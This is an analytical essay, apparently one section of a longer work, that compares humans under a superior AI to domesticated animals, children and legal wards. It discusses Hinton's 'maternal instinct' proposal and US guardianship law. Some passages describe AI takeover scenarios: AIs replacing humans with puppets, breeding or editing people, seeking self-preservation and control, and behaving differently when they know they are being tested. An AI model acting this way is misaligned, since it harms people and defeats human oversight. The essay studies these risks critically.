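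Belyaev's tame foxes did not have smaller brains than the unselected ones. Both groups lived in cages and ate what people gave them, so neither needed more intelligence than the other. This fits the idea that an easy life, rather than tameness, reduces brain size, but it doesn't prove it. A smaller brain also doesn't necessarily make an animal less intelligent, since dogs read human gestures well. Brain size is therefore poor evidence that people in an AI's care would become stupid.

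### Why an AI might prefer different humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. According to Dineen's (2026) university course post on chapters 5 and 6, the book says that an AI wouldn't want humans even as pets, because we are flawed.

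In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that happens to acquire a drive resembling conservationism. They suggest it might preserve "a version of humanity that it has edited to be more palatable to it". They note that people who want to protect nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, or parasites that eat animals alive, if they could, because they also care about other things. An AI's drive to preserve humans would likewise compete with its other drives, which might be very strange.

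An AI might also replace humans altogether. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some horses outlived their usefulness because people loved them. But they think even fewer would have survived if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate. Soares takes the idea further with a parable in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, where an AI destroys humanity and fills galaxies with vaguely human-shaped puppets. With nobody there to watch, the puppets perform dances whose exaggerated features satisfy drives the AI picked up in training.

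The argument behind these cases is that a keeper usually values only certain features of its dependants, such as their company or their looks. A human would provide those features imperfectly, along with much that the keeper didn't want. A sufficiently capable keeper could make something that provided them better, and would then have little reason to keep the human.

Flat-faced dogs offer some support, since breeders reshaped them to please people who were fond of dogs.

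Cats are weaker evidence that keepers change the animals they keep. They have lived with people for thousands of years, yet Lord and colleagues report that their skulls are indistinguishable in shape from those of African wildcats. But people had little control over how cats bred, and most wanted them to catch mice, which they already did. A superior AI might have far more control over human reproduction and be harder to satisfy.

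The argument also leaves out attachment to individuals. Someone who loves an old, half-deaf Labrador doesn't swap it for a better one. If an AI cared about particular people this way, it would not want to replace them, but their grandchildren would be less safe. The same devoted owner may choose the next puppy for its looks, and domestication has always worked by selecting the next generation.

### Breeding, rewards and habit

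An AI could change humans by deliberate breeding or editing, by rewarding some people more than others, or by making everyone depend on it. These changes would happen at very different speeds, and only the first requires the AI to intend it.

The forum post *Are we the Wolves now?* describes how deliberate change might begin. An AI encourages people with preferred traits to have children together, then introduces genetic changes that prevent disease or improve thinking. Eventually it controls all human reproduction. The post asks whether this would be bad, since the resulting people might suffer much less than we do. Many parents would gladly accept the early steps, so it is hard to say where they should stop.

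Changing humans by breeding would be slow, since ten human generations take 250 years or more, whereas foxes can breed at a year old. It may also leave much unchanged. Dogs still bite and cattle still kick after thousands of years of domestication, according to an essay from Human Progress. Editing genes directly could be much faster and go further. The essay describes a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants diners to eat it and recommends its best cuts, and uses it as a model for AI that never resists being switched off. An AI with enough skill could presumably apply the same idea to humans. The edited people would then say they were happy with the arrangement, but this would be weak evidence that it was good for them.

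A keeper could change humans by rewarding some of them, without planning their breeding. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that humanity is more likely to be domesticated than to go extinct. It describes a scenario in which AI systems survive by finding and rewarding human champions, and compliant people enjoy driverless taxis and private aircraft while dissidents and their families are increasingly shut out. Some early wolves may have become dogs in a similar way, if the bolder and friendlier ones got more scraps and raised more pups.

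Rewards would domesticate humans in the biological sense, however, only if the favoured people had more surviving children and the traits that won them favour were partly inherited. Neither is guaranteed. In many countries richer people have had fewer children than poorer ones, so an AI that made its favourites rich might reduce their share of the next generation. Rewards could still change behaviour much sooner, because people copy those who do well.

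Dependence can change people within a single lifetime. *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a Gresham College lecture by the computer scientist Jones (2026), describes a "Dog AI Life" in which groceries order themselves, software spots illness before symptoms appear, and algorithms arrange people's social lives. Life becomes safe and smooth, but people gradually lose the habit of providing for themselves. Jones contrasts this with a "Cat AI Life", in which AI helps but people can refuse it or leave. His current examples include sensors that monitor older people at home. His own team at Swansea University worked with older people on a system that instead showed them their household data so they could interpret it themselves.

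This isn't strictly domestication, because children whose parents can't cook or find their way home are born no more docile than other children. The next generation could in principle relearn what the last had forgotten, but if nobody still knew how to run the farms and power stations, there might be no safe way to begin. Minsky had the same worry in 1970 about switching off the computers that ran a country. Dependence also doesn't require a superior AI, so it could be well advanced before one arrived.

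### Valuing humans as they are

A keeper might not want a more convenient dependant. Some conservationists value a wild animal because it is wild, and would think less of a tamer or prettier version. A superior AI might feel the same way about humans and see the puppets in Soares's parable as worthless fakes, much as an art collector sees a flawless copy.

To leave humans as they are, an AI keeper would need unusually specific goals. It would have to value actual people and their descendants, rather than some quality that a substitute could provide. This concern would also have to withstand competition from the AI's other goals, including any wish to make people happier. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a small preference for humans would survive that competition intact.

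A keeper that left humans as they are would also have to let them change. An AI that held humanity to the values of the 2020s would stop people from changing their minds, and Yudkowsky and Soares call a future locked into present-day values dystopian. They are equally wary of an AI that lets humanity develop but steers it towards the AI's own tastes. The keeper would need to protect people's ability to direct their own development, even when the keeper disliked the result.

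Leaving humans as they are might require a good deal of restraint. Jones borrows the term "re-wilding" from ecology for an approach to AI that intervenes less and leaves room for inefficient choices. But too much restraint would be neglect. A keeper that valued human wildness above all else might let a child die of malaria when it could easily have cured her. A better goal would be to help people in ways they would accept if they understood the choice. That would allow a cure for malaria and might allow some genetic changes, but it would rule out making people docile and then asking for their consent.

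Yudkowsky and Soares think it is possible in principle to build an AI that does what people mean, without anyone first listing every human value. They consider this unrealistic with today's methods, which train an AI's behaviour without revealing what goals produce it. They argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time may not be 95% nice, because its kindness might depend on the limited options it has had so far.

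The long list of ways an AI's concern could go wrong doesn't tell us how likely any of them is. Developers train an AI on human writing and reward it for treating people well, so its goals aren't picked at random. Human Progress's essay compares this to the way breeders made dogs friendly, which gives some reason for hope. Breeders could see how their dogs behaved around children before choosing which ones to breed, but nobody can observe how an AI treats people it is able to remake until it has that ability.

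## Does the relation of parent and child fit humans and AI?

Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to settle how an AI will treat people before it can remake them. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it would care for people as a mother cares for her baby.

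Hinton argues that a smart AI that acts on its own will soon try to stay alive and get more control, and that people can't expect to dominate something much smarter than they are (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He said of AI, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

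Hinton has repeated the proposal many times since, though he doesn't present it as the best possible future. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*, he has called for a ban on developing superintelligence but expects more powerful AI to arrive anyway because it is so useful. He described the maternal proposal as "the best I can do here, so far". He also doubts that anyone is working towards a good outcome. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, quotes him as saying that short-term profit drives the owners of AI companies and curiosity drives researchers.

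Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton's reason for wanting AI to be like a mother and not like an assistant: people can sack an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother". Hinton is candid that people couldn't dismiss such an AI. They would depend on it wanting to treat them well, as a baby depends on its mother.

### Would the instinct last?

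Hinton argues that an AI with a maternal instinct wouldn't want to delete it, even if it could do so by rewriting its own code. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports, in Spanish, that he explained this at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026 by comparing the AI to a mother. She may want to sleep when her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her out of bed, because she knows the baby would suffer. Zhao (2025) reports the same argument and adds that Hinton expects technology executives to resist his idea because they assume humans must stay in control.

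The reply is valid but limited. Anyone who judges a change by her present goals will reject one that defeats them, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the same point about AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). But the argument assumes an AI that already cares about people more than about anything that competes with them. It also applies equally to a flawed instinct. An AI that cared for humans as some parents care for a child they can't bear to let go would want to keep caring that way.

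Human mothers are also less reliable than the comparison suggests. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued in *Mother Nature* (1999) that a mother's commitment to a newborn depends partly on her circumstances, including how much help she has. In parts of 18th- and 19th-century Europe, parents left a large share of newborns at foundling homes, where many of them died. Poverty was often the reason. A superior AI wouldn't be poor, so it might do better, but this history gives little support to the idea that a mother's care is unconditional.

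Hinton says only that most caring AIs would keep the instinct. According to BetaKit, he expects them to protect people from AIs that go wrong. The University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?* reports a similar remark from a lecture at the university. This could work if the caring AIs were stronger than the ones that went wrong and did not have the same fault. AIs trained by the same method might well share its failures.

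It would be hard to tell whether an AI had the maternal instinct at all. In Tenerife, Hinton spoke of a "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. An AI may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, so one that seemed motherly in a test might not be.

No one has a proven way to build a maternal instinct into AI. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) says that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligent system put human safety first. Asked in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, Hinton answered "Not really". Balogh's *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) quotes that answer and then attempts a very small version of the proposal.

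Balogh first reverses the roles and makes the AI the child, because somebody must teach it to care before it can be a mother. In Balogh's simulated world, a few people become thirsty at random, and a program called the child can either bring them water or continue its own task, which earns it a reward. It has two steps to answer a request, and sometimes the water is poisoned and the child has to replace it first. A second program, the mother, teaches the child to rate how acceptable each action is for the person it affects, and then leaves. After that, a veto limits the child to actions it has learned to rate as acceptable or, if there are none, to the least bad one.

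Balogh proves that a program whose goals and inputs leave out the other person's fate will learn the same behaviour whichever outcomes count as harmful, so care has to come from outside. Lowering the score of harmful actions by a proportion wasn't enough, because a large enough reward for the child's own task could outweigh the reduction. A veto on harmful actions held however large the reward grew, and the protected programs did no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

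The mechanism held, however, because the child had no way to remove it. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep it, the part of Hinton's argument that most needs support. The guarantees also cover a world that Balogh could describe completely, with 27 kinds of situation and action. Balogh did not test a child more capable than its mother.

### What the critics say

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects, in Boran's summary, that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. A machine could at best simulate caring, and simulated caring doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave when its incentives change.

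In Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré objects instead that "maternal instinct" is weak science. She draws on the writer Chelsea Conaboy to argue that parents often learn to bond with a baby by looking after it. Brain scans of fathers offer some evidence for this. In *Father's brain is sensitive to childcare experiences*, Abraham, Hendler and colleagues (2014) scanned 89 first-time parents as they watched videos of themselves with their babies. In fathers raising a child without a mother, activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, was similar to that in mothers who did most of the care.

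Dupré's objection counts more against Hinton's choice of words than against his proposal. If people can come to care deeply for a child they never carried, pregnancy isn't essential, and perhaps training could do for a machine some of what practice does for a father. This doesn't answer Thagard's objection, because the fathers had mammalian brains and hormones to begin with. But his objection isn't decisive, because a baby needs its mother to get up at night for years, and it would be no worse off if something other than oxytocin got her up. Still, we know from long experience that hormones and habit keep most parents caring for their children, and we have no such experience of whatever would take their place in an AI.

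Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought Hinton was proposing a simpler version of an idea of his own. An essay on illuminem describes LeCun's idea, which he calls "objective-driven AI". Such a system could act only to complete objectives that people had given it, within guardrails built into its design. LeCun suggested empathy as one of the guardrails. Hinton thinks that letting people set the objectives will fail once the machine is much smarter than they are.

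Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford and an old friend of Hinton's, rejects the comparison. "I think that's the wrong way to frame it," she told CNN, in a report carried by ABC 17 News. She called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A baby has dignity but very little agency, so Li and Hinton disagree about what people should settle for. Hinton's case depends on people having no better option. If people could keep control of advanced AI, or decline to build it, Li's answer would be plainly better. Hinton's support for a ban suggests he might agree.

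Boran calls the proposal sexist in its assumptions, if not in its intent, because it treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female. The argument would work just as well with "parental instincts". It is harder to answer her other complaint, that a comforting metaphor distracts from holding to account the small, privileged group of people who build AI in a few companies, with their own incentives and blind spots. Human governance couldn't restrain a superior AI directly, since nobody could overrule it, but it could affect whether anyone builds one, who does, and how.

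### Does a baby control its mother?

A baby affects what its mother does. Even before it can roll over, it can get an adult out of bed four times a night. Bornstein, Putnick and colleagues (2017), in *Neurobiology of culturally common maternal responses to infant cry*, observed 684 new mothers in 11 countries. When their babies cried, the mothers in every country tended to pick them up, hold them or talk to them.

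But the mother decides what the baby's cry means and what to do about it, even though the cry sets off responses she already has. She holds the baby still when it screams during a vaccination, and she doesn't give it a knife because it cries for one. Control ordinarily includes being able to get what one wants when the other party disagrees, and by that test the mother is in control.

Mothers respond to their babies' needs because of evolution. Over millions of years, mothers who ignored their babies left fewer descendants, so mothers alive today mostly descend from those who didn't. But the biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974) that a child benefits from taking more than its parent benefits from giving, because the parent also has other children, present or future, to raise. Weaning is a familiar example. A mother's genes benefit when her baby survives,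 but a superior AI would get no such benefit from humans. Its developers would have to build in a caring response themselves, and they could get it wrong.

Cuckoos show that parental care can be triggered without kinship. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the foster parents feed the chick until it is several times their size. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) found that a single cuckoo chick begs with a call resembling that of a whole brood of reed warblers, which gets it about as much food as a brood. This is encouraging for Hinton, since humans wouldn't be an AI's offspring either. But the reed warblers are responding to a call, and they will work hard to feed whatever makes it. An AI with a similar drive might just as readily care for something else that seemed helpless enough. Yudkowsky and Soares have the same worry when they imagine an AI replacing people with substitutes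 it finds more satisfying.

If control means this sort of influence, Hinton's claim that there is only one case of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent is too strong. The cuckoo and the dog that begs a second dinner from its owner are also cases. If control means command, ministers who give orders to cleverer generals are a better example, but they rely on laws that other people will enforce, and the gap in ability is small. Hinton may well be right that there are no other cases of command across a very large gap, but a baby doesn't command its mother either.

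Hinton has also used the parent-child relation in the opposite direction, in a way that is probably closer to everyday life with small children. Boran reports Hinton's warning that a superintelligent AI could manage people as an adult manages a three-year-old, by offering the digital equivalent of sweets.

### Power that is meant to end

The parent-child comparison draws its strength more from the limits people have put on the parent's power than from the baby's power. John Locke gave the classic account of these limits in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), answering Robert Filmer's argument that kings hold a father's authority over their subjects. Locke replied that even fathers hold this authority only temporarily, until their children grow into the equality they are born to. He compared parents' rule to swaddling clothes, which age and reason loosen until they drop off.

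Locke derived parents' power from their duty to look after a child who can't yet look after itself. If a father abandons the child, his power passes to a foster father who takes on the duty. Locke held that once a son is old enough to understand the law he lives under, he is as free as his father. Hinton's proposal would give an AI a mother's power over adults, which seems closer to Filmer's view that kings have a father's power over their subjects than to Locke's account of parents.

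The law has turned much of this into rules. When a child has no parent able to act, or inherits money, a court may appoint a guardian. The guardian has a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to use power over another person's affairs for that person's benefit and to answer for how it is used. A guardian of property typically has to list what the child owns, keep it separate from the guardian's own money, and send regular accounts to the court. The guardian also can't secretly buy a house the child owns for less than it is worth.

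Parents have more freedom, and nobody audits their spending. But Elizabeth and Robert Scott argued in *Parents as Fiduciaries* (1995) that their power, too, is best understood as granted by law for the child's sake. In England, the Children Act 1989 requires courts to treat the child's welfare as the paramount consideration when deciding how the child is brought up. It also lets them place a child in the care of the local authority if the child is suffering, or likely to suffer, significant harm because of the care it is getting. In March 2024, English local authorities were looking after more than 80,000 children, most of them under court orders.

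A child can't end a mother's authority, but a judge can, on the evidence of teachers, doctors and neighbours. If she refuses to hand the child over, the police enforce the decision. Together, these people are stronger than she is. Nobody would have that advantage over a superior AI, except perhaps another AI.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg added a limit on how parents may use their power while it lasts. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), he described rights that adults hold in trust for a child until she is old enough to use them. A six-year-old can't choose a career or a spouse, but her parents can wrong her now by making sure she never can. One of his examples was *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that a child might want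 to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer.

No parent can keep every option open. Practicing piano takes time away from gymnastics, and a child whose parents refuse to choose for her may end up good at neither. A child's right to an open future makes more sense as a ban on closing off too many options, or on closing them off for the parent's convenience. An AI that held humanity's future in trust would have to leave room for plans nobody has made yet, which might mean saving resources it could use immediately.

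In *Child-Rearing with Minimal Domination* (2021), Anca Gheaus asks how much power parents should have. She starts from the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of *domination*: being exposed to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other uses it. Kindness doesn't remove domination, which is why Sparrow counts even a kindly kept pet as unfree. Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) examines Sparrow's argument and quotes Pettit's view that people dominate you when they interfere in your choices according to their own idea of your interests.

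Gheaus argues that, by this standard, parents as we know them dominate their children. Almost anyone can become a parent and remain one, and parents' power goes well beyond what a child needs. She would still keep parenthood, because children would lose too much without it, but she would limit parents' power to what care requires. For example, a father needs the power to stop his toddler running into the road, but it is much less clear that he needs the power to cut her off from her grandparents because he has fallen out with them.

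Her principle would let a superior AI do a good deal to rescue people but very little to manage their lives. It might let the AI prevent a nuclear war, but it wouldn't let the AI choose anyone's job. However, parents' power comes partly from law, so a legislature could reduce it. A superior AI's power would come from its abilities, so it would still have that power even if it used less of it.

### Two standards for growing up

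Guardianship of a child ends when the child is mature, which could mean either as capable as the guardian (*parity*) or able to run her own affairs (*competence*). The choice between these standards hardly matters for human parents and their children, since most children meet one within a few years of meeting the other.

The law ends parental control when a child is competent, and uses age as a rough measure of competence. When England lowered the age of majority from 21 to 18 in 1970, Parliament didn't first establish that 18-year-olds knew as much as their parents. In *Gillick* (1985), a case about contraceptive advice to girls under 16, the House of Lords held that a child could consent to medical treatment once she had enough understanding and intelligence to grasp what it involved, even if she knew less than the doctor. Requiring children to match their parents' knowledge would have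 odd results. A brilliant surgeon's son might stay under her control until he was 40, while less able friends whose parents knew less were free at 15.

Daniel Wikler considered the choice between these standards in *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), whose title uses the language of its time. He asked what entitles people of average intelligence to restrict the choices of those with mild intellectual disabilities. If the reason is that they are cleverer, then a gifted minority would be entitled to restrict everyone else. Most people would want to reject that conclusion, and they can do so by saying that competence has a threshold. Anyone who can handle a task well enough is competent at it, and any further ability is surplus.

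By the competence standard, nearly all adults have already grown up, and a superior AI would have no more claim to be their guardian than a chess champion has. The AI might give excellent advice, but that wouldn't entitle it to enforce the advice. A doctor who probably knows better than you whether you should drink less still can't lock away your alcohol. Hinton seems open to a similar view. ABC Color reports that in Tenerife he questioned whether intelligence should determine who has more rights, given that humans may soon not be the most intelligent.

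Another difficulty Wikler saw is that thresholds depend on the tasks. Society sets the difficulty of a tax return or a loan agreement roughly where ordinary adults can cope. If the tasks become harder, some competent people become incompetent, though they themselves haven't changed. A superior AI could make everybody incompetent in this way. If AI systems negotiated every mortgage with one another, in 10,000-page contracts that changed by the hour, a woman who had run a business for 30 years might no longer understand what she was agreeing to when she bought a flat.

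If an AI keeper with a fiduciary duty made a person's contracts too complicated for her to manage, it couldn't fairly use her incompetence as a reason to take over. A human guardian who tangled a child's finances until she couldn't manage them at 18 would have to answer for it in court. It would be better to simplify the contracts, or to give her an adviser who explains them and then does as she says. Simpler contracts might be less efficient, though. The remedy also requires someone to be responsible, and there might be no guardian to blame if many AI systems made the world complicated by competing with one another.

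The competence standard also applies to an AI when humans are treated as the parents. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) cites a comparison by Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, a think tank, in which today's narrow systems are small children, AI with general abilities is a teenager, and superintelligence is an adult. The paper proposes that people shape an AI's goals firmly at first, then reduce their control as it develops, negotiating each stage with it. This treats a future AI more respectfully than most schemes do. But an AI raised this way would be free to leave once it matured, and human children don't always look after their parents.

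### If humans improved too

Children can catch up with their parents because adults have more or less stopped developing. An AI might not stop, so someone who accepts parity could not count on humans reaching it, even with drugs, gene editing or implants that improve the brain.

Suppose we could measure ability with a single score, which we can't, and that humans start at 100 and a superior AI at 1,000. Enhancement raises the human score by 5% a year, which would be very fast, while the AI's score rises by 20% a year. These numbers are invented.

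| Year | Humans | AI | AI score divided by human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 163 | 6,192 | 38 |
| 20 | 265 | 38,338 | 144 |
| 50 | 1,147 | 9.1 million | 7,936 |

Each year the ratio grows by a factor of 1.20/1.05, or about 1.14. It grows whenever the AI improves faster than humans, and stays at ten if both improve at the same rate.

In year 48 the human score passes 1,000. Humans are then as capable as the AI was when it first took charge of them, and so by that measure they are fit to look after a whole civilization of people like us. Yet by the parity standard they are further from adulthood than ever. According to a slide at Hinton's Toronto talk, a maternal AI would want humans "to realize their full but rather limited potential", but people in year 48 would have some reason to resent that description of their potential.

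The gap could close if the AI stopped improving, perhaps because it reached physical limits. If it stopped in year 20, humans who kept up their 5% would catch up about 102 years later. They might catch up sooner by connecting their brains to AI, though it would be debatable how much of the result was human. Either way, they would probably need the AI's help, or at least its permission. Unlike a parent, who can't stop a daughter from growing, an AI that controlled enhancement could stop humans from advancing, and it might sincerely believe that they were happier as they were.

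### How children fare on the three measures

In terms of *welfare*, children with capable parents do very well. They get years of attention from people who would often give up their own comfort for them, and in rich countries nearly all of them survive to adulthood. The exceptions are serious, because a child with cruel or overwhelmed parents has few ways to escape. A superior AI with the instinct Hinton describes might match good parents and have more to give, but no one knows whether developers can build one.

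A child's *autonomy* starts near zero and rises. A pet dog has no more say over its life at ten than it had at two, but a child of ten chooses her friends and many of her meals, and at 18 she can move out. Good parents prepare her to live without them. Humans under a maternal AI would start as adults who already run their own lives, so becoming its babies would take autonomy away from them. By the parity standard, they might never get it back.

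A child has better *security* than a pet because her parents are usually attached to her in particular, a court can remove her if they fail, and the arrangement has an end date. Hinton's proposal tries to supply the attachment. It has no court, although other caring AIs might act as one, and it has no end date unless the AI accepts the competence standard. The end date probably improves how parents behave long before it arrives, because they know the child will become an adult who can judge how they raised her and decide whether to visit.

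## What happens to wards who are not expected to become independent?

If a court appoints a guardian for an 82-year-old woman with advanced dementia, the arrangement will probably last until she dies. Her guardian, unlike a child's, doesn't need to consider how she will judge it in ten years. Humans who never caught up with a superior AI might be in a position closer to hers than to a child's, if the AI treated the gap as a reason to manage their affairs.

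A *ward* is a person whose affairs a guardian legally manages because a court has judged the person unable to manage them. This incapacity is often real, though courts sometimes exaggerate it. Governments have also called whole peoples wards, falsely claiming that they couldn't manage their own affairs, and the claim served the governments' interests.

### How an adult becomes a ward

In the United States, guardianship is mostly a matter of state law. The National Council on Disability's *Beyond Guardianship*, a 2018 report by a federal advisory agency, describes the usual steps. Someone who knows the person, often a parent, an adult child or a social worker, files a petition claiming that the person is incapacitated. The court notifies close relatives, and in most states it appoints a lawyer for the person. Depending on the state, this lawyer argues for what the person wants or for what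 the lawyer thinks best. An expert assesses the person's capacity and a judge holds a hearing, which can be very short if nobody objects. If the judge finds that the person can't make some or all decisions and needs someone else to make them, the court appoints a guardian, who must file a plan and reports.

What happens to the ward's rights varies by state, but they generally fall into three groups.

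| What happens to the right | Examples |
|---|---|
| The ward loses it, and nobody else can use it | Marrying, voting, driving, having a job |
| The guardian can use it on the ward's behalf | Signing contracts, managing money, choosing where the ward lives and whom the ward sees, consenting to medical treatment |
| The guardian can use it only with a specific court order | Committing the ward to an institution, filing for divorce, consenting to sterilization or abortion |

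Most state laws require judges to remove no more of a ward's rights than necessary, but judges often remove nearly all of them. *Understanding the Gap* cites a study of public guardianship, in which the guardian is a government body or its contractor. In that study, courts limited the guardian's powers in fewer than 10% of cases. Congressman Claude Pepper said in 1987 that the typical ward had fewer rights than the typical convicted felon.

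Guardians tend to see guardianship differently. One told the Council that it was in the person's best interest and wasn't a way of controlling anyone. A lawyer at a public guardian's office asked what would happen if someone who read at a second-grade level signed a contract and sold their house. The worry is reasonable, and a court that ignored it would fail people who need protection.

A guardian can do what seems best for the ward, a standard called *best interests*, or try to choose what the ward would have chosen if able, which is called *substituted judgment*. The National Guardianship Association generally recommends substituted judgment. A superior AI might be extremely good at predicting what a person would choose. But the person would still not be making the choice, just as a ward isn't when her guardian, without asking, orders exactly the dinner she would have ordered.

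### Courts that can't count their wards

The usual estimate is that 1.3 million American adults have guardians. Brenda Uekert of the National Center for State Courts based it on the few states with reasonably reliable records, and warned that it is hard to extrapolate from them to the whole country. According to the National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment*, researchers at the National Center for State Courts had suggested 1.5 million in 2011. The difference probably reflects poor data rather than a fall in the number of wards. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Guardianship Bill of Rights Act of 2026*, treats the rough estimate as a minimum, giving the number as "at least" 1.3 million.

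Record-keeping is part of the problem. Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Scan of the Legal, Policy, and Practice Context and Considerations*, found that some states mark a guardianship case as closed when the judge appoints the guardian, even though the court's job of supervising the guardian begins then. Other states leave the records with counties and have no way to combine them. Yet Uekert estimates that courts oversee at least $50 billion of wards' assets.

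Official inquiries have found serious abuse but haven't established how common it is. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, collected hundreds of allegations from 45 states and the District of Columbia. GAO's *Guardianships* (2010) then examined 20 closed cases, in which guardians had improperly taken $5.4 million from 158 people. In Missouri, a former taxi driver serving as guardian embezzled more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease and spent some of it on a Hummer. County workers found the man living in the guardian's filthy basement, wearing an old shirt and a diaper. GAO chose cases that had already led to a finding of guilt or liability, so they can't be used to estimate how often guardians steal. In 12 of the 20 cases, the courts' failure to oversee guardians helped them get away with it.

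GAO also invented two applicants for guardian certification, one with bad credit and one using a dead person's Social Security number. They met the requirements in all four states where investigators tried, although GAO had picked states that didn't require fingerprints or lengthy training. Six years later, GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) still described the extent of abuse by guardians as unknown. Teaster and colleagues found in 2023 that it was unknown even in states that monitored guardians aggressively.

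The abuse may be rare. Most guardians are probably relatives or friends, and many do exhausting work for little or no money. Teaster and colleagues cite a six-state study which found that financial exploitation of older adults happened more often through powers of attorney, which don't require a judge, than through guardianship. But a ward with a bad guardian depends on a court noticing, and many courts don't know how many wards they have.

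### Getting out

Every state allows a court to end a guardianship and restore the ward's rights. *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights* (Wood and Pogach, 2018) reports that an American Bar Association study published in 2017 found 275 such cases in four states over three years, an average of about 23 a year in each state. Indiana, a mid-sized state, had about 7,000 wards in 2012. If the four states had similar numbers of wards, which is only a guess, about one ward in 300 regained their rights each year. The 2026 Senate bill calls restoration "very rare" but doesn't give a newer figure.

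A low rate can be reasonable, because many wards will never recover. Dementia was the reason for 41% of guardianships in a New York study that excluded people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. A low rate is harder to justify for young people. In a sample of cases from 14 Texas counties, 51% involved someone who was turning 18. Such a person could be a ward for 60 years and may learn a great deal in that time.

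The procedure for ending a guardianship discourages anyone from finding out whether the ward still needs it. Wood and Pogach report that only 12 states guarantee a lawyer to a ward who wants to end the guardianship. Lawyers may hesitate to take the case because a court has already ruled that the client can't make contracts, including one to hire a lawyer. In most places the ward then has to prove capacity, and eight states require clear and convincing evidence. The guardian may oppose the request, either to protect the ward or to keep an income. Guardians are supposed to tell the court when a ward no longer needs them, but Pollock and Rusciano (2020) say in *Right to Counsel in Restoration of Rights Cases* that this doesn't always happen.

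Wood and Pogach give the example of a woman in her mid-thirties in Washington, DC, who couldn't consent to life-saving treatment during a medical crisis. A court appointed a relative to consent for her. She survived and moved to a nursing home. She wanted to leave and seemed able to live in the community, but her guardian wouldn't help her plan for it, and she had to win a court case to get her rights back. The guardianship had probably saved her life, but it continued after the reason for it had ended.

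The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years under a conservatorship, California's version of adult guardianship. She released albums and performed for years in Las Vegas during that time, while her father controlled her money and drew a salary from it. A judge ended the arrangement in November 2021, a few months after Spears denounced it in court and chose her own lawyer. By then, millions of fans were also demanding her freedom. Most wards don't have fans or a fortune to attract reporters.

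### Deciding with help

Supported decision-making helps people without taking away their rights. The person chooses supporters, such as friends or relatives, who explain the options and help communicate the decision, but the person makes it. The best-known American example is Jenny Hatch, a Virginia woman with Down syndrome. After a bicycle accident in 2012, she moved in with friends who employed her at their thrift store. Her parents sought guardianship, and under a temporary order she had to live in a group home, where she said she felt like a prisoner. The judge eventually let her return to her friends and made them her guardians for medical and safety decisions for one year, with supported decision-making during that year and afterwards. Even her victory therefore included some guardianship, though it was temporary and she had chosen the guardians.

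The idea has strong backing in international law. Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. States must give them the support they need to exercise that capacity and protect them from conflicts of interest and undue influence. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention interpreted Article 12 as requiring states to abolish guardianship and replace it with support. The committee said that if nobody can discover what a person wants, even after a serious effort, supporters should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than on what they think is good for the person. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it.

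One objection is that some people can't decide even with support. A man in a coma has no view on his operation, and a woman in a severe psychotic episode may refuse food because she believes it is poisoned. Someone else has to decide for them, and calling that person a supporter makes it harder to see who is responsible. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that the committee's interpretation could lead to people with mental illness losing their health, their liberty and even their lives. The American law professor Lawrence Frolik, whom the Council quotes, has suggested that autonomy and dignity may be unattainable goals for guardianship reform. Colombia abolished guardianship for disabled adults in 2019, but its courts can still appoint a supporter for someone who can't express a preference by any means.

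The objection is right about those cases, but it can't justify the much larger system that has developed around them. Hatch, for example, could say where she wanted to live. The Council also recommends developing capacity assessments that allow for people who need help with decisions but can still make their own. Many people without disabilities need that kind of help when they choose a pension.

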